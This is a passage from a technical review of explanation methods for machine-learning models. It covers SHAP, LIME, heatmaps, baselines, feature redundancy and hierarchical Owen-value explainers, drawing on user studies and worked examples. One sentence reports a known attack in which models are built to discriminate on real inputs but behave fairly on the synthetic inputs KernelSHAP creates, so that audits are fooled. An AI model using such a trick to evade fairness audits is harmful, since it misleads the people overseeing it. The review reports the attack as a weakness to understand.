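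In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a follow-up with 900 recruits, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two tasks, in which participants had to work out a recommendation themselves or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it. With two, five or ten lines, each extra line added only about one second on average, and length had no significant effect on accuracy.

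The instructions put accuracy before speed, which may explain why participants slowed down more than they erred. They could take longer over harder explanations. Both teams also excluded people who failed the practice questions. A doctor or loan officer with a queue of cases may not take the extra time and could make more mistakes instead.

Rules are also easier to search than attributions, because a reader can scan for the rules that apply and ignore the others. Attributions add up, so a reader who skips 90 of 100 small ones may miss most of the effect. If each line took one to four seconds however long the list was, a list of 1,000 would take between 17 minutes and about an hour, but neither team tested more than ten lines.

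Lage and colleagues also tested newly defined concepts, where one line names a combination of conditions and later lines use that name. Each new concept added about six seconds, several times as much as an ordinary line, and people were faster when the conditions were written out in full. Fewer units may therefore not mean less work if the reader has to learn what each one stands for. This also matters when software groups pixels or columns.

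### Experiments with SHAP

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested SHAP on a task much like fraud detection, in which a person decides whether a classifier's alert is correct. All participants saw the case and the model's confidence score, and for some cases they also saw SHAP values. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on five features. They were right in 61% of cases with SHAP and 59% without, and a further test showed that any difference in accuracy was probably smaller than five percentage points. They reported almost the same mental effort in both conditions (4.8 and 4.7 on a nine-point scale).

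In the second experiment, 57 participants used 13 features to predict whether a pupil would pass mathematics. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or effort. This result is less certain because the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm.

SHAP changed which features people considered, but it didn't measurably improve their judgments. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw a large SHAP value for the number of absences mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP.

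An explanation can also seem useful when it contains no information. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) therefore included a placebo, a bar chart of random importance scores. The 796 participants compared explanations of two models that predict Airbnb listing prices and chose the model they thought was more accurate. Each person saw only one type of explanation, but the number of bars varied from 1 to 19 over ten trials. The "dense" version of the data had 19 numerical features, and the "sparse" version added eight more, most of them yes/no columns.

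| Explanation | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP beat the placebo by 3 percentage points on the dense data and 9 on the sparse data. Without the placebo for comparison, SHAP's 69.5% on the sparse data would look like a gain of almost 20 points over guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller displayed error. That strategy is right in half of the dense examples and 60% of the sparse ones, close to the placebo results.

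The study found no evidence that the number of bars affected people's choices. This may differ from the advantage of two features over eight because the tasks were different. A reader predicting a model's output needs to account for every important contribution, while a reader choosing between two models may need only a few suspicious bars and can ignore the rest. The study tested only lists of up to 19 bars.

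Even short explanations can be hard to understand. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) showed SHAP or LIME explanations with five features to 46 people with technical backgrounds. Participants understood SHAP significantly less well for cases near the model's decision boundary, where its predictions are least certain. One possible reason is that attributions for and against a class nearly cancel out there, so no single feature decides the prediction. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under European data-protection law, some participants called SHAP plots uninformative or "too difficult for me". Others thought a customer could use the plots to see where to ask further questions, even without fully understanding them.

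### Can attributions make a long input easier to handle?

Every extra feature gives the reader more to take in, with or without an explanation. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save effort once a case has too many features to hold in mind, because it directs the reader to a few of them. Their study used 13 features, which may have been too few to show this.

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) provides some support for the idea, though from simulated people. The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while they guessed a model's classifications from five attributes. Without an explanation, the students considered only a few of the attributes. With signed attributions, they all added up the bars for and against each class, often looking only at the largest bars and turning to the small ones when the result was close.

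Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, again with five attributes, and wrote a computer model of the strategies. Its results closely matched those of the participants. The researchers used the model to simulate people who saw between one and nine attributes. As the number of attributes grew, the simulated users became less accurate without explanations but more accurate with signed attributions.

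This is evidence against the assumption that more features always make a prediction harder to understand. But the simulation leaves out much of the difficulty of reading many attributions. In its strategy for signed attributions, the simulated user adds up every value, and handles nine bars as easily as one, whereas the real students often skipped the small bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for later studies with people.

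The task also favours attributions. Participants have to guess the model's output, and anyone who adds up the signed attributions correctly can name the predicted class without understanding why any attribute matters. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues took the attributions away, only 32 to 65% of the sessions fitted the adding strategy, depending on the data set. In the rest, people seemed to rely on a few attributes they had learned to watch. People who had trained with explanations still did better than those who had never seen any.

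Other evidence favours longer explanations. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations helped people accurately understand how a recommender system worked. A very short explanation may be easy to remember but wrong about many cases.

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) try to avoid this choice by presenting the details in stages. Their method first explains typical cases with a few simple factors, such as $17,000 per bathroom for smaller houses. For larger houses, it then adds only what changes, an extra $51,000 per bathroom. The reader learns one set of numbers and a few corrections instead of two separate explanations. A long list of attributions could also be presented in stages, with the largest first and the others available on request. People would have less to read at once, but when a prediction has thousands of equally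 small attributions, their size gives no basis for choosing which to show first.

### Is a heatmap easier to read?

People usually read image attributions as a heatmap, in which software colours each pixel or patch according to its attribution. The viewer sees at a glance which areas are bright, which makes a heatmap of 50,176 values much easier to read than a table of 50 numbers. But viewers group the pixels by eye, and mostly take in the position and rough shape of a few areas rather than the individual values.

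The colour scale also affects what people see. In the photograph with a total effect of 0.6, suppose one pixel has an attribution of 0.01 and the others share the remaining 0.59 equally. Each of the others then has about 0.1% of the brightest pixel's value, which looks the same as zero on a scale of 256 shades from zero to the maximum. The heatmap shows one bright dot on a black background, although the dot accounts for less than 2% of the effect. Cutting off the scale at a lower value would make the other pixels visible, but the dot would then look no more important than they do.

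Some displays show only the most relevant 5% of an image's pixels. For this photograph, that is about 2,500 pixels, far more than anyone could read as numbers. But if the pixels contribute equally, the display still hides 95% of the effect.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's output. In the study, 64 people predicted whether an image classifier would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, everyone saw 12 similar examples with the classifier's results, and half also saw heatmaps of the examples. Those who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't.

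That difference is less than one extra correct answer out of 14, and it only just reached statistical significance. Random guessing would give seven correct answers. The heatmaps led people to notice particular image features that the classifier responds to, but this barely helped them predict its output on a new picture.

The heatmaps in this experiment came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network to score each pixel. Alqaraawi and colleagues also tried LIME in pilot tests, but most participants preferred maps that followed the outlines of objects to LIME's patches. The result is therefore evidence about how people read pixel-level heatmaps in general, not about the quality of SHAP or LIME.

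*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of the 47 that compared people with and without heatmaps, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts overlap because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They do not measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

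Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or fault in the model, as with the wolf classifier that relied on snow. Viewers can often recognise such a fault from where the heatmap is bright, because a bright area on the background is suspicious whatever its exact values. Heatmaps rarely helped when people, even medical experts, had to classify the image themselves. Müller points out that heatmaps show where the model found relevant information but not what it did with it.

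Experiments by Colin and colleagues, included in the review, show this limit. In each one, people had to guess a model's prediction. Heatmaps helped when the model relied on a bias, and when people had to learn how it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help people understand why it confused two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the heatmaps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. If the model relies on the fox's face in both cases, a more precise map of the face doesn't explain the mistake.

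Heatmaps can also do harm. In several of the reviewed studies they slowed people down or overloaded them, and in others they made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction. Some medical experts saw signs of disease in normal images after a heatmap had highlighted an area. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighting words in a text increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

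A heatmap avoids the limit on how many separate numbers a person can read, but only for questions whose answer is a location. It also requires neighbouring units to belong together, as they do in a photograph, where a cluster of bright pixels may be an ear or a wheel. A table with 5,000 columns has no such layout. If software arranged the columns in a grid, a bright cluster might mean only that those columns were next to each other in the file.

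### From 19 bars to 50,176 pixels

The experiments on lists used few items compared with the inputs for which people now compute SHAP and LIME:

| What people read | Their task | Most items tested |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME bars for one prediction | Guess the predicted class | 5 |
| Coefficients of a price model | Guess the predicted price | 8 |
| Lines of rules | Check or work out a recommendation | 10 |
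| SHAP values for an alert | Decide whether the alert is correct | 13 |
| SHAP bars for each of two models | Choose the more accurate model | 19 |

None of these experiments had people read hundreds of SHAP or LIME attributions. The heatmap studies involve many more values, but more than half of the ones Müller reviewed used Grad-CAM, which relies on the network's internal activity. Only about a tenth used LIME, and SHAP was not among the four most common methods. The review does not cover studies published after its search ended in February 2024.

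Researchers often fill this gap with George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. The estimate is a reasonable argument against long lists, but it doesn't set a value for K, because a reader with a printed list doesn't have to remember all of it. An item can also be a larger unit that the reader already knows, as when "CIAFBINSA" is read as CIA, FBI and NSA. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining tabular models with typical examples, calls for experiments to find a similar limit for tables.

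Weerts and colleagues also wanted to repeat their experiments with more features. A direct test could use one model with 500 units and show different groups the top 5, 20, 100 or all 500 attributions, alongside a placebo list of each length. It would need some predictions that depend on a few units and others that depend on hundreds, because a short list may work well for the first kind and mislead people about the second. It should also include tasks that need only part of the list, such as checking whether a postcode affected a loan decision, which requires looking up one attribution even if there are 5,000. Understanding why the model refused the loan may require hundreds.

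## What does removing one unit mean when others carry the same information?

When many units carry the same information, a prediction can depend on hundreds of them even though each has a small attribution. Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same colour, and a long letter of complaint may express anger in twenty places. Removing one pixel or one angry word barely changes the model's output because the model can still use the rest.

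### Twenty copies of one clue

In the extreme case, an input consists of n identical units, and the model outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The units together determine the output, but each unit's credit depends on how a method measures it.

Removing one unit from the full input has no effect, because the remaining units carry the same information. Adding one to an empty input raises the output by 1. The Shapley value gives all the credit in each order to the first unit added, and each unit comes first in 1/n of the orders, so each gets 1/n. In an equally weighted linear fit over all masks, a unit's weight is its average effect across the 2ⁿ⁻¹ masks of the other units. That effect is 1 for the mask that removes all the others and 0 for the rest, so the weight is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

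| Measure | 2 units | 5 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one from the full input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one to the empty input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Linear fit, all masks equally likely | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |
| Linear fit, all mask sizes equally likely | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.013 |

The last row resembles the 2016 version of LIME, which first draws the number of units to keep. If every number from 0 to 20 is equally likely, one mask in 21 is empty, compared with one in a million when all masks are equally likely. Each unit's weight is then 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)). LIME's proximity weights would usually reduce it further, because the empty mask is the furthest from the input. If the program is instead equally likely to keep or remove each unit, 1,000 masks of 20 units have only a 0.1% chance of including the empty one. Without the empty mask, every output is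 1 and every unit's weight is zero.

A correct attribution can therefore be tiny even when the information behind it determines the output. Suppose the model also adds 0.1 for an unrelated unit. That unit's Shapley value is 0.1, twice that of each of the twenty copies, so it ranks first. Yet the copies together account for 1.0 of the total of 1.1, and they would receive that full 1.0 if the user scored them as a single unit.

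You also can't tell from the attributions that the units are copies. The Shapley values and the equally weighted fit are both the same as for the shape detector in the section on LIME, even though that detector needs every patch of the shape and this model doesn't need any particular unit.

Redundant units can also change the attributions of other units. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers data sets with a duplicate column. In the earlier example v = 4A + 2B + 4AB, the Shapley values are 6 for A and 4 for B. Suppose the data also contain an exact copy of B, and that knowing either column is as good as knowing both. A contributes 4 if it is added before both columns and 8 otherwise, so its value rises to 6.7. B and its copy get 1.7 each, or 3.3 together. With nine identical columns in place of B, A gets 7.6 and each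 of the nine gets 0.27.

The model's predictions are the same in all three cases. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could therefore report different figures for a sensitive column, depending on whether the auditors include a duplicate of that column.

### Masks that create impossible inputs

Values that replace removed units may contradict the units that remain. For example, a program might keep a patient's age of 6 and take "three children" from another patient's record. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the third of a model's three input columns is always the product of the first two. If the program keeps the first two and draws the third from other rows, almost every masked input breaks this rule. The model wasn't trained on such rows, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but the attributions are still computed from them.

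Large inputs tend to have many such rules. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When they replaced some of a digit's pixels with pixels from other digits, they got a scatter of fragments. Their network could make sensible predictions only when most of the original pixels were kept, so the attributions depended mainly on those cases. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, warn that correlated or unrealistic inputs can also distort the size and sign of attributions in weather and climate models.

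Frye and colleagues also measured how often unrealistic inputs lead to a wrong explanation. They generated tables with 20 columns. In 99% of the rows, every column was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. The remaining 1% of rows were outliers, in which the first five columns were readings of the opposite value. A correct explanation of an outlier should rank these five columns highest.

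Frye and colleagues' outlier detector classified every row correctly. But when they replaced removed columns without regard to the ones they kept, the Shapley values failed to rank the right five columns highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds with the most noise. The error rate was far lower when the replacements matched the remaining columns. Mixing columns from different rows had created new outliers, and the detector responded to those too. Frye and colleagues had designed the data themselves, so they could draw perfectly consistent replacements, which is rarely possible with real data.

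People can also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave fairly on the unusual inputs KernelSHAP creates. The attributions then make these models look fair.

### What should replace a removed unit?

A removed unit can be replaced with a fixed baseline, values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining units (interventional SHAP), or values consistent with those units (conditional SHAP), as described in the section on exact computation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the last two using a model that takes two columns of 0s and 1s and returns the first. In the data, the columns are always equal, and both are 1 half of the time. The table gives the Shapley values for an input where both are 1, and adds two fixed baselines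 for comparison.

| Replacement for a removed column | First column (used) | Second column (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawn from the data (interventional) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Consistent with the other column (conditional) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With conditional replacement, either column is enough to determine the output, so the unused column gets half of the credit. If 999 unused columns always equalled the one the model uses, the used column would get 0.0005. Conditional replacement thus makes correlated columns redundant in the same way as the identical units in the example, even if the model uses only one of the columns.

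Fixed baselines take little compute, but a unit that already equals its baseline always gets zero credit, as a zebra's black stripes would with a black baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a baseline of zero can also give odd results for tables, because the meaning of zero depends on how the column is coded. Blurring is another option for images, but Covert and colleagues note that it leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable.

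*OperatorSHAP* (2026) examines how the choice of baseline affects attributions for neural networks that simulate physical processes. For a two-dimensional model of flow through porous material, a baseline of zero and a baseline equal to the sample's mean produced very different attribution maps. The faithfulness scores barely differed, so they could not be used to choose between the maps.

Baselines also affect the tests used to compare explanation methods. The deletion test replaces pixels with baseline values, starting with the pixels that have the highest attributions, and measures how quickly the model's output falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran this test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look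 better by choosing a baseline that suits it.

Picard and colleagues then checked whether each baseline removed the information in an image without making the image too unlike the training data. None of the existing baselines did both well. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even for an image containing only the baseline. This also matters for SHAP, because its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output on the original image and its output on the baseline image.

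Inpainting, in which another model fills the gap with plausible content, didn't solve the problem either, partly because of redundancy. If a dog's body is still visible, the inpainting model may paint the missing head back in, which makes the picture realistic but restores the information the mask was supposed to remove.

Two studies tested baselines for variants of Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients on the way from a baseline to the input. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the original method's benchmark score rose from 0.16 with an all-zero baseline to 0.30 with a blurred image, while the proposed variant stayed between 0.31 and 0.35. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines and finds that their effects depend on the network, with no systematic pattern.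 Neither study tested SHAP or LIME, but both make it doubtful that one baseline suits every image model.

### Why consistent replacements are hard to find

Conditional replacement requires the distribution of the removed features given the remaining ones. Each set of removed features needs its own distribution, so Kumar and colleagues count 2ⁿ distributions for n features.

The most direct approach is to use rows from the data that match the input on every column the mask keeps. But matching rows become scarce as the mask keeps more columns. With a million rows and independent, evenly split yes/no columns, a mask that keeps 20 columns leaves about one match. With precise measurements such as blood values, the only match may be the input itself, even if the mask keeps just one column.

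Any single column then identifies the row and therefore determines the output, so the first column added gets all the credit. As with the identical units, every column ends up with the same Shapley value, regardless of how the model uses it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also finds that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

Several methods estimate the distributions instead. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) fills in the removed columns with values from the rows most similar to the input on the remaining columns, but when there are many columns, even those rows may not be close to the input. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on tables.

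Frye and colleagues propose two methods. The first trains a generative model to learn the distributions and fill the gaps with values that fit the remaining features. The second trains a separate network to predict the original model's output from a masked input, without modeling the distributions. It was more accurate on all four data sets they tested. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average output given the remaining features, which is the conditional value function, so one network can replace all 2ⁿ distributions. The table shows the mean squared error of this network and of independent replacement when each predicts the model's output on a complete input from only some of its features.

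| Data set | Features | Independent replacement | Trained network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 13 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 27% |
| Drug use | 10 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 30% |
| Abalone | 8 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 69% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 73% |

The improvement depends on more than the number of features. The abalone data have only eight, but these are closely related lengths and weights of shellfish, and the improvement was almost as large as for the 784 pixels. Some error is unavoidable because the remaining features don't fully determine the output.

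This comparison favours conditional replacement by design, since the conditional value function has the lowest possible error on this measure. It is good evidence that a network can learn that function for hundreds of pixels, but it does not test whether an explanation should use it.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Kumar and colleagues call choosing between the two kinds of replacement a catch-22. Independent replacement tests the model on inputs that could never occur. Conditional replacement requires much extra modelling and can assign importance to columns the model does not use. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by constructing cases where exact Shapley values are zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

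Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement by arguing that a model's inputs cause its output, however those inputs are related in the outside world. To find out what one input does, a researcher should therefore set it to a value and leave the others as they are. Observing that value in the data, by contrast, also makes some values of the other inputs more likely. On this view, an input that the model ignores should always get an attribution of zero.

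One argument for conditional replacement comes from probability theory. Covert and colleagues prove that only this way of removing features keeps the outputs on different masks consistent with each other and with the data distribution. Sarpong and Commey also cite a warning by Aas and colleagues that independent replacement can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the column for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people. The overall Shapley value for sex fell to zero with independent replacement but stayed similar with conditional replacement.

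Frye and colleagues see this as hidden dependence on sex, since other columns can reveal sex. But zero is correct if the question is whether the network responds to the column itself. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination needs to know whether predictions are related to sex through any column. Conditional values can reveal that, but they don't prove discrimination. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index. Conditional values still credited the index because it is correlated with columns the model did use.

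Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They first consider applicants who want to lower the default risk that a lender's model predicts for them. When the applicants' top-ranked features were set to the average one by one, the predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings than with conditional ones. But the model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the amount by which setting it to the average lowers the log-odds.

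The advice can fail for other models. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and averages 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, and x gets an attribution of +2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, although the positive attribution might suggest that a larger x would help.

In their second case, Chen and colleagues searched for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. A Lasso model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, so the researchers found more of the 40 genes with them than with interventional values.

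Interventional values for elastic net, a regression method that spreads weight across correlated columns, gave results similar to conditional values for the original model. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. Researchers who want to learn about the data and can choose the model may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation.

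*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these choices matter to people who use the explanations. It compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The version with a zero baseline agreed poorly with those that drew replacements from the data. Explanations consistently made participants more confident, but no version made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation. Standard measures of faithfulness and sparsity poorly predicted which explanations people found clear.

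## Does grouping pixels, sounds or video frames solve the problem?

Scoring redundant features as one unit, as with the twenty copies of one clue, avoids some of these problems. Grouping also requires fewer model calls and gives the reader fewer scores to read. Cutting a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 reduces n from 50,176 to 196.

Grouping the pixels of a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches cuts the time for an estimate from 84 minutes to 20 seconds, assuming 100 masks per pixel or patch and a millisecond per model call. Trying every mask is still impossible, since 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹ possible masks. With 16 patches of 56 by 56 pixels, there are only 65,536 masks, which take about a minute to run.

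### Regions and what they hide

Square patches often cut through objects, so LIME uses superpixels instead. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes several algorithms that find them. Quick-Shift, the LIME library's default, links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser cluster of similar colour and position, and the user can't directly set the number of regions. SLIC, which lets the user choose roughly how many regions to make, spreads centres over the image in a regular grid, assigns each pixel to a nearby centre with a similar colour, then moves the centres and repeats.

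With any algorithm, each region gets one number, which doesn't show how the parts inside it differ. If one half of a patch raises the output by 5, the other half lowers it by 5, and the effects add up, the patch gets an attribution of zero, the same as a patch with no effect. Grouping can also give credit to something irrelevant. In the example v = 4A + 2B + 4AB, a unit that contains both B and C gets 4, and the reader can't tell that C has no effect.

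Grouping can change the attributions of units outside the group. In the model v = 12ABC, the output is 12 when all three units are present and 0 otherwise, so each unit has a Shapley value of 4. If the user merges A and B, the 12 is split equally between two units instead of three. The attribution of C rises from 4 to 6, although the model, the input and C have not changed. The merged unit also gets 6, while A and B had 8 in total, so the Shapley value of a patch is not generally the sum of the values of its pixels.

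Some properties, such as the sepia tone in the example from Ribeiro and colleagues, have no location. A user could add a unit for the tone, so that removing the unit turns the whole picture grey, but they would first have to suspect that the tone matters.

### The same picture, cut differently

Schallner and colleagues measured how much the choice of superpixels affects LIME's explanations of a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they compared LIME's top region with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.52 with Quick-Shift's default settings and 0.89 with tuned ones. It reached 0.96 with the SLIC algorithm and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed.

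The gap between 0.52 and the other figures is large partly because Schallner and colleagues tuned the alternatives to maximise this same index. The index also measures agreement with a person, not faithfulness to the network.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* makes a broader comparison, explaining one classifier's predictions for scanned invoices, budgets and forms while changing only how the pixels are grouped. Some versions use the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. In the table, stability is the rank correlation between repeated runs. Insertion restores the regions of a masked page from most to least important and averages the model's output along the way, so higher scores are better. Deletion removes the regions in the same order, so lower scores are better.

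| Units | Stability | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-Shift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one unit for the rest of the page | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid for the rest | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

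The paper recommends units that follow a document's structure, and text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores. But a plain grid that ignores the page's content gave the most stable explanations. Stability fell as the number of units grew, so having fewer of them may explain much of the advantage over superpixels.

The first two of the three versions with text boxes differ by a single unit, yet the insertion score falls from 0.76 to 0.18. This is likely because masking the extra unit turns the whole background black, which leaves a page unlike any in the training data. How a segmentation treats the area outside the text can therefore matter as much as how it treats the text.

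Segmentation also affected whether LIME revealed a fault in the model. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that happen to indicate their class, and classifiers are known to rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first for 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions for only 5 of those 15, and its average rank for the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the paper around it. Even if a 4 by 4 grid gave stable explanations, it would put the code in a region covering a sixteenth of the page.

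*LIMEcraft* (2021) also warns that slight noise in an image can alter automatic superpixels and therefore the explanation, and it lets users choose the regions by hand. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) uses Segment Anything, a large pretrained segmentation network, to find objects and their parts, and arranges them in a tree so that users can choose the level of detail. These regions are easier to name, but a person's choices or a second network's output now limit what the explanation can show. If the classifier relies on a texture that crosses several objects, regions that follow the objects will split that texture.

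### Owen values and the partition explainer

With a fixed segmentation, the user can't correct a badly drawn region without starting again. Coarse-to-fine methods start with large regions and split some of them further. The SHAP library's partition explainer does this with a tree of nested groups and computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for features that belong to groups.

The Shapley value averages over every order of arrival, while the Owen value averages only over the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. Suppose A and B form a group in the model v = 12ABC. Four orders keep them together: A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The last unit to arrive always gets the full 12. C is last in two of the four orders, and A and B are last in one each, so the Owen values are 3 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C.

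The group's total is 6, the same as it would get as a single unit. According to SHAP's documentation, the partition explainer accounts for correlated features this way. Grouping solves part of the problem with duplicates. In the previous section, adding a copy of B to the model v = 4A + 2B + 4AB raised A's Shapley value from 6 to 6.7. If B and its copy form a group, A's value stays at 6, and B and its copy get 2 each. With nine copies in the group, A's value is still 6. But the user has to know which features belong together, and dividing the credit within the group still requires masks that separate its features.

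The tree can make Owen values differ from Shapley values only if the model has interactions among three or more units. An interaction between just two units is split equally between them, whatever the tree. If an order keeps the groups together, so does its reverse, so each of the two units arrives first equally often.

The algorithm scores each half of a region by measuring its effect with the other half absent and then present, and averaging the two results. Each further level doubles both the number of regions and the number of situations in which each one is tested. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, prove that a balanced tree with d levels takes on the order of 4ᵈ model calls. Since n units need about log₂ n levels, the number of calls grows roughly as n², as SHAP's documentation also states. That means roughly 38,000 calls for 196 patches. Scoring all 50,176 pixels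 would take 2.5 billion calls, or 29 days at a millisecond each.

In practice, the user therefore sets a limit on the number of calls, and the program works as follows:

1. Measure the effect of the whole image.
2. Split the region with the largest total attribution into two. For images, SHAP's standard tree cuts each rectangle in half along its longer side.
3. Repeat until the calls run out.
4. Spread the attribution of each remaining region evenly over its pixels.

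Each split takes two calls, so 500 calls allow about 250 splits. The heatmap still colours 50,176 pixels, but it contains at most about 250 different values, each covering 200 pixels on average. SHAP's *Partition explainer* page says the program often leaves credit on whole groups in this way. The page describes this as reasonable for connected parts of an image or text but often undesirable for tables, where columns in the same group would share credit.

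The program can also fail to split a region whose parts matter. A region whose halves contribute +5 and −5 has a total of zero, so the program will split almost any other region first. If the calls run out before the program splits this one, both halves appear to have no effect.

### Better trees for images

Rectangles may need many cuts to isolate an object, and every extra level adds a lot of computation. Rashid and colleagues therefore build the tree from the image. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest score, based on its colour range, area and perimeter. After n − 1 merges, the n pixels form one region. The explainer then works down the tree from the top, splitting the regions with the most credit.

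Rashid and colleagues tested this method, ShapBPT, on seven tasks with classifiers, an object detector and a system for finding defects. On average it outperformed SHAP's rectangles, and with only 100 calls it beat most of the other methods. However, two of the four scores measured overlap with the outline of an object, which favours regions that follow outlines even if the network doesn't use them. This objection doesn't apply to one task, in which the "model" returned the visible share of the object's pixels, and ShapBPT also did better than rectangles there with the same number of calls. It also won a preference study with 20 students, some of whom mentioned its crisp appearance, but preference is weak evidence of faithfulness.

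Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, use the model itself to build the tree. They find initial regions by detecting edges, run the model on each region alone, and merge neighbours with similar outputs. They prove that a region the model recognises always lies within larger regions it also recognises. But the proof assumes that the output for a merged region is about the average of the outputs for its parts, which isn't generally true of a network with interactions. For example, in v = 12ABC, each unit alone gives 0, but all three together give 12.

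On one ImageNet benchmark, Zhou and colleagues' method overlapped better with the objects' outlines than SHAP did (0.34 against 0.28) but matched the boxes around them less well (0.47 against 0.61). They also report that SHAP's running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but in their timings, 64 times as many pixels took only about 2.6 times as long, as one would expect from a program that makes a limited number of calls.

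### Splitting only the regions that matter

Hierarchical SHAP, or h-Shap, saves more calls by ignoring any region that appears irrelevant. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the image into quarters, run the model on all 16 masks of the four quarters, and compute their exact Shapley values.
2. Drop every quarter whose value is not above a threshold.
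3. Divide each remaining quarter into four and repeat, with everything outside that quarter masked.
4. Stop at a minimum size and give all the regions found the same attribution.

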